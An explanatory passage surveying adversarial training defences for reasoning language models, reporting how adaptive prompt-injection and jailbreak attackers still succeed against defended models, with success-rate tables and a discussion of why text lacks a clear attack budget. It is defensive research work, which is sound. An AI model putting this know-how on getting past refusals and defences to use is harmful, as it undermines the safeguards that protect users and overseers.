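A newer method gets more out of stored prompts by changing what the model learns from them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, worked with five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model on pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack added or with the request rewritten. One version of the training teaches the model to give the attacked prompt the response that the undefended model gave to the clean one. The other matches the two models'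 activations, the numbers their layers compute:

$$\sum_{\ell,\,t} \left\| h_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}})_{\ell,t} - h_\phi(x_{\text{clean}})_{\ell,t} \right\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ denotes the activations of the model being trained, and $h_\phi$ those of the frozen, undefended model. The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and the last few positions $t$ before the model starts its answer. There are usually about six of these positions, and they are the same in both prompts. As in LBGAT, a clean model supplies the training targets.

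For prompt injection, the stored attacks were simple templates. Shah and colleagues tested the finished models with other fixed templates, and with a small language model that they trained separately against each defended model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, matched responses | Fixed, matched activations | Adapted, no defence | Adapted, matched responses | Adapted, matched activations |
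|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 17.8% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

The adapted attack had eight attempts at each example and needed only one success, which accounts for part of the rise from 2.5% to 94.4%. But the extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise. Matching responses on Qwen3-8B gave almost no protection against an attacker who could adapt.

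The results for jailbreaks were much better. Shah and colleagues trained each model on only about 100 stored rewrites that had worked on the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, the adapted attack succeeded on 100% of requests before training, 30% after matching responses, and none after matching activations. On Gemma-4-E4B, it succeeded on 57% after matching responses and 33% after matching activations.

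The undefended models already refuse many harmful requests when someone asks plainly. Matching activations teaches the model to treat a rewritten request as it would the plain one, so a few examples may be enough. The method works less well for injections, perhaps because the hidden instruction is often harmless and the model has no existing refusal to draw on.

The adapted attacker in these tests saw only the model's replies. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attack using gradients might still succeed. In the jailbreak experiment, matching activations lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 80.3% to 75.0%.

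*HarmBench* and similar benchmarks make defences easy to compare on the same prompts, but those prompts do not change in response to a defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that adaptive attackers have broken several defences that had strong results on fixed benchmarks.

### No simple budget for text

For images, a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel defines exactly which changes an attacker may make. Text has no equivalent limit, so attacks on text classifiers combine several rules, such as a list of allowed synonyms, a maximum number of replacements and a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences. Small changes to these rules can greatly change measured robustness.

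*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports that when people rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, the average was 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 that stood for "agree". With stricter similarity rules and an added grammar check, the attack's success rate against the same BERT model on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Loose rules also put wrong labels into the training data. Ivgi and Berant found an attack that replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. A trainer who stored this example would label a negative sentence "positive". The enlarged DeepFool perturbations caused the same problem with digits.

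For language models, even these rules don't apply, because a jailbreak can use any wording that gets the harmful answer. *MixAT* sets an $\varepsilon$ for its embedding perturbations, but most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any words, and a paraphrase can lie far outside the limit. Robustness within that $\varepsilon$ therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the prompts people can type. It is also harder to check for masking by raising the budget until every attack succeeds. A tester can allow the attacker more queries or attempts instead, but if the attack still fails, the search may have missed a prompt that works.
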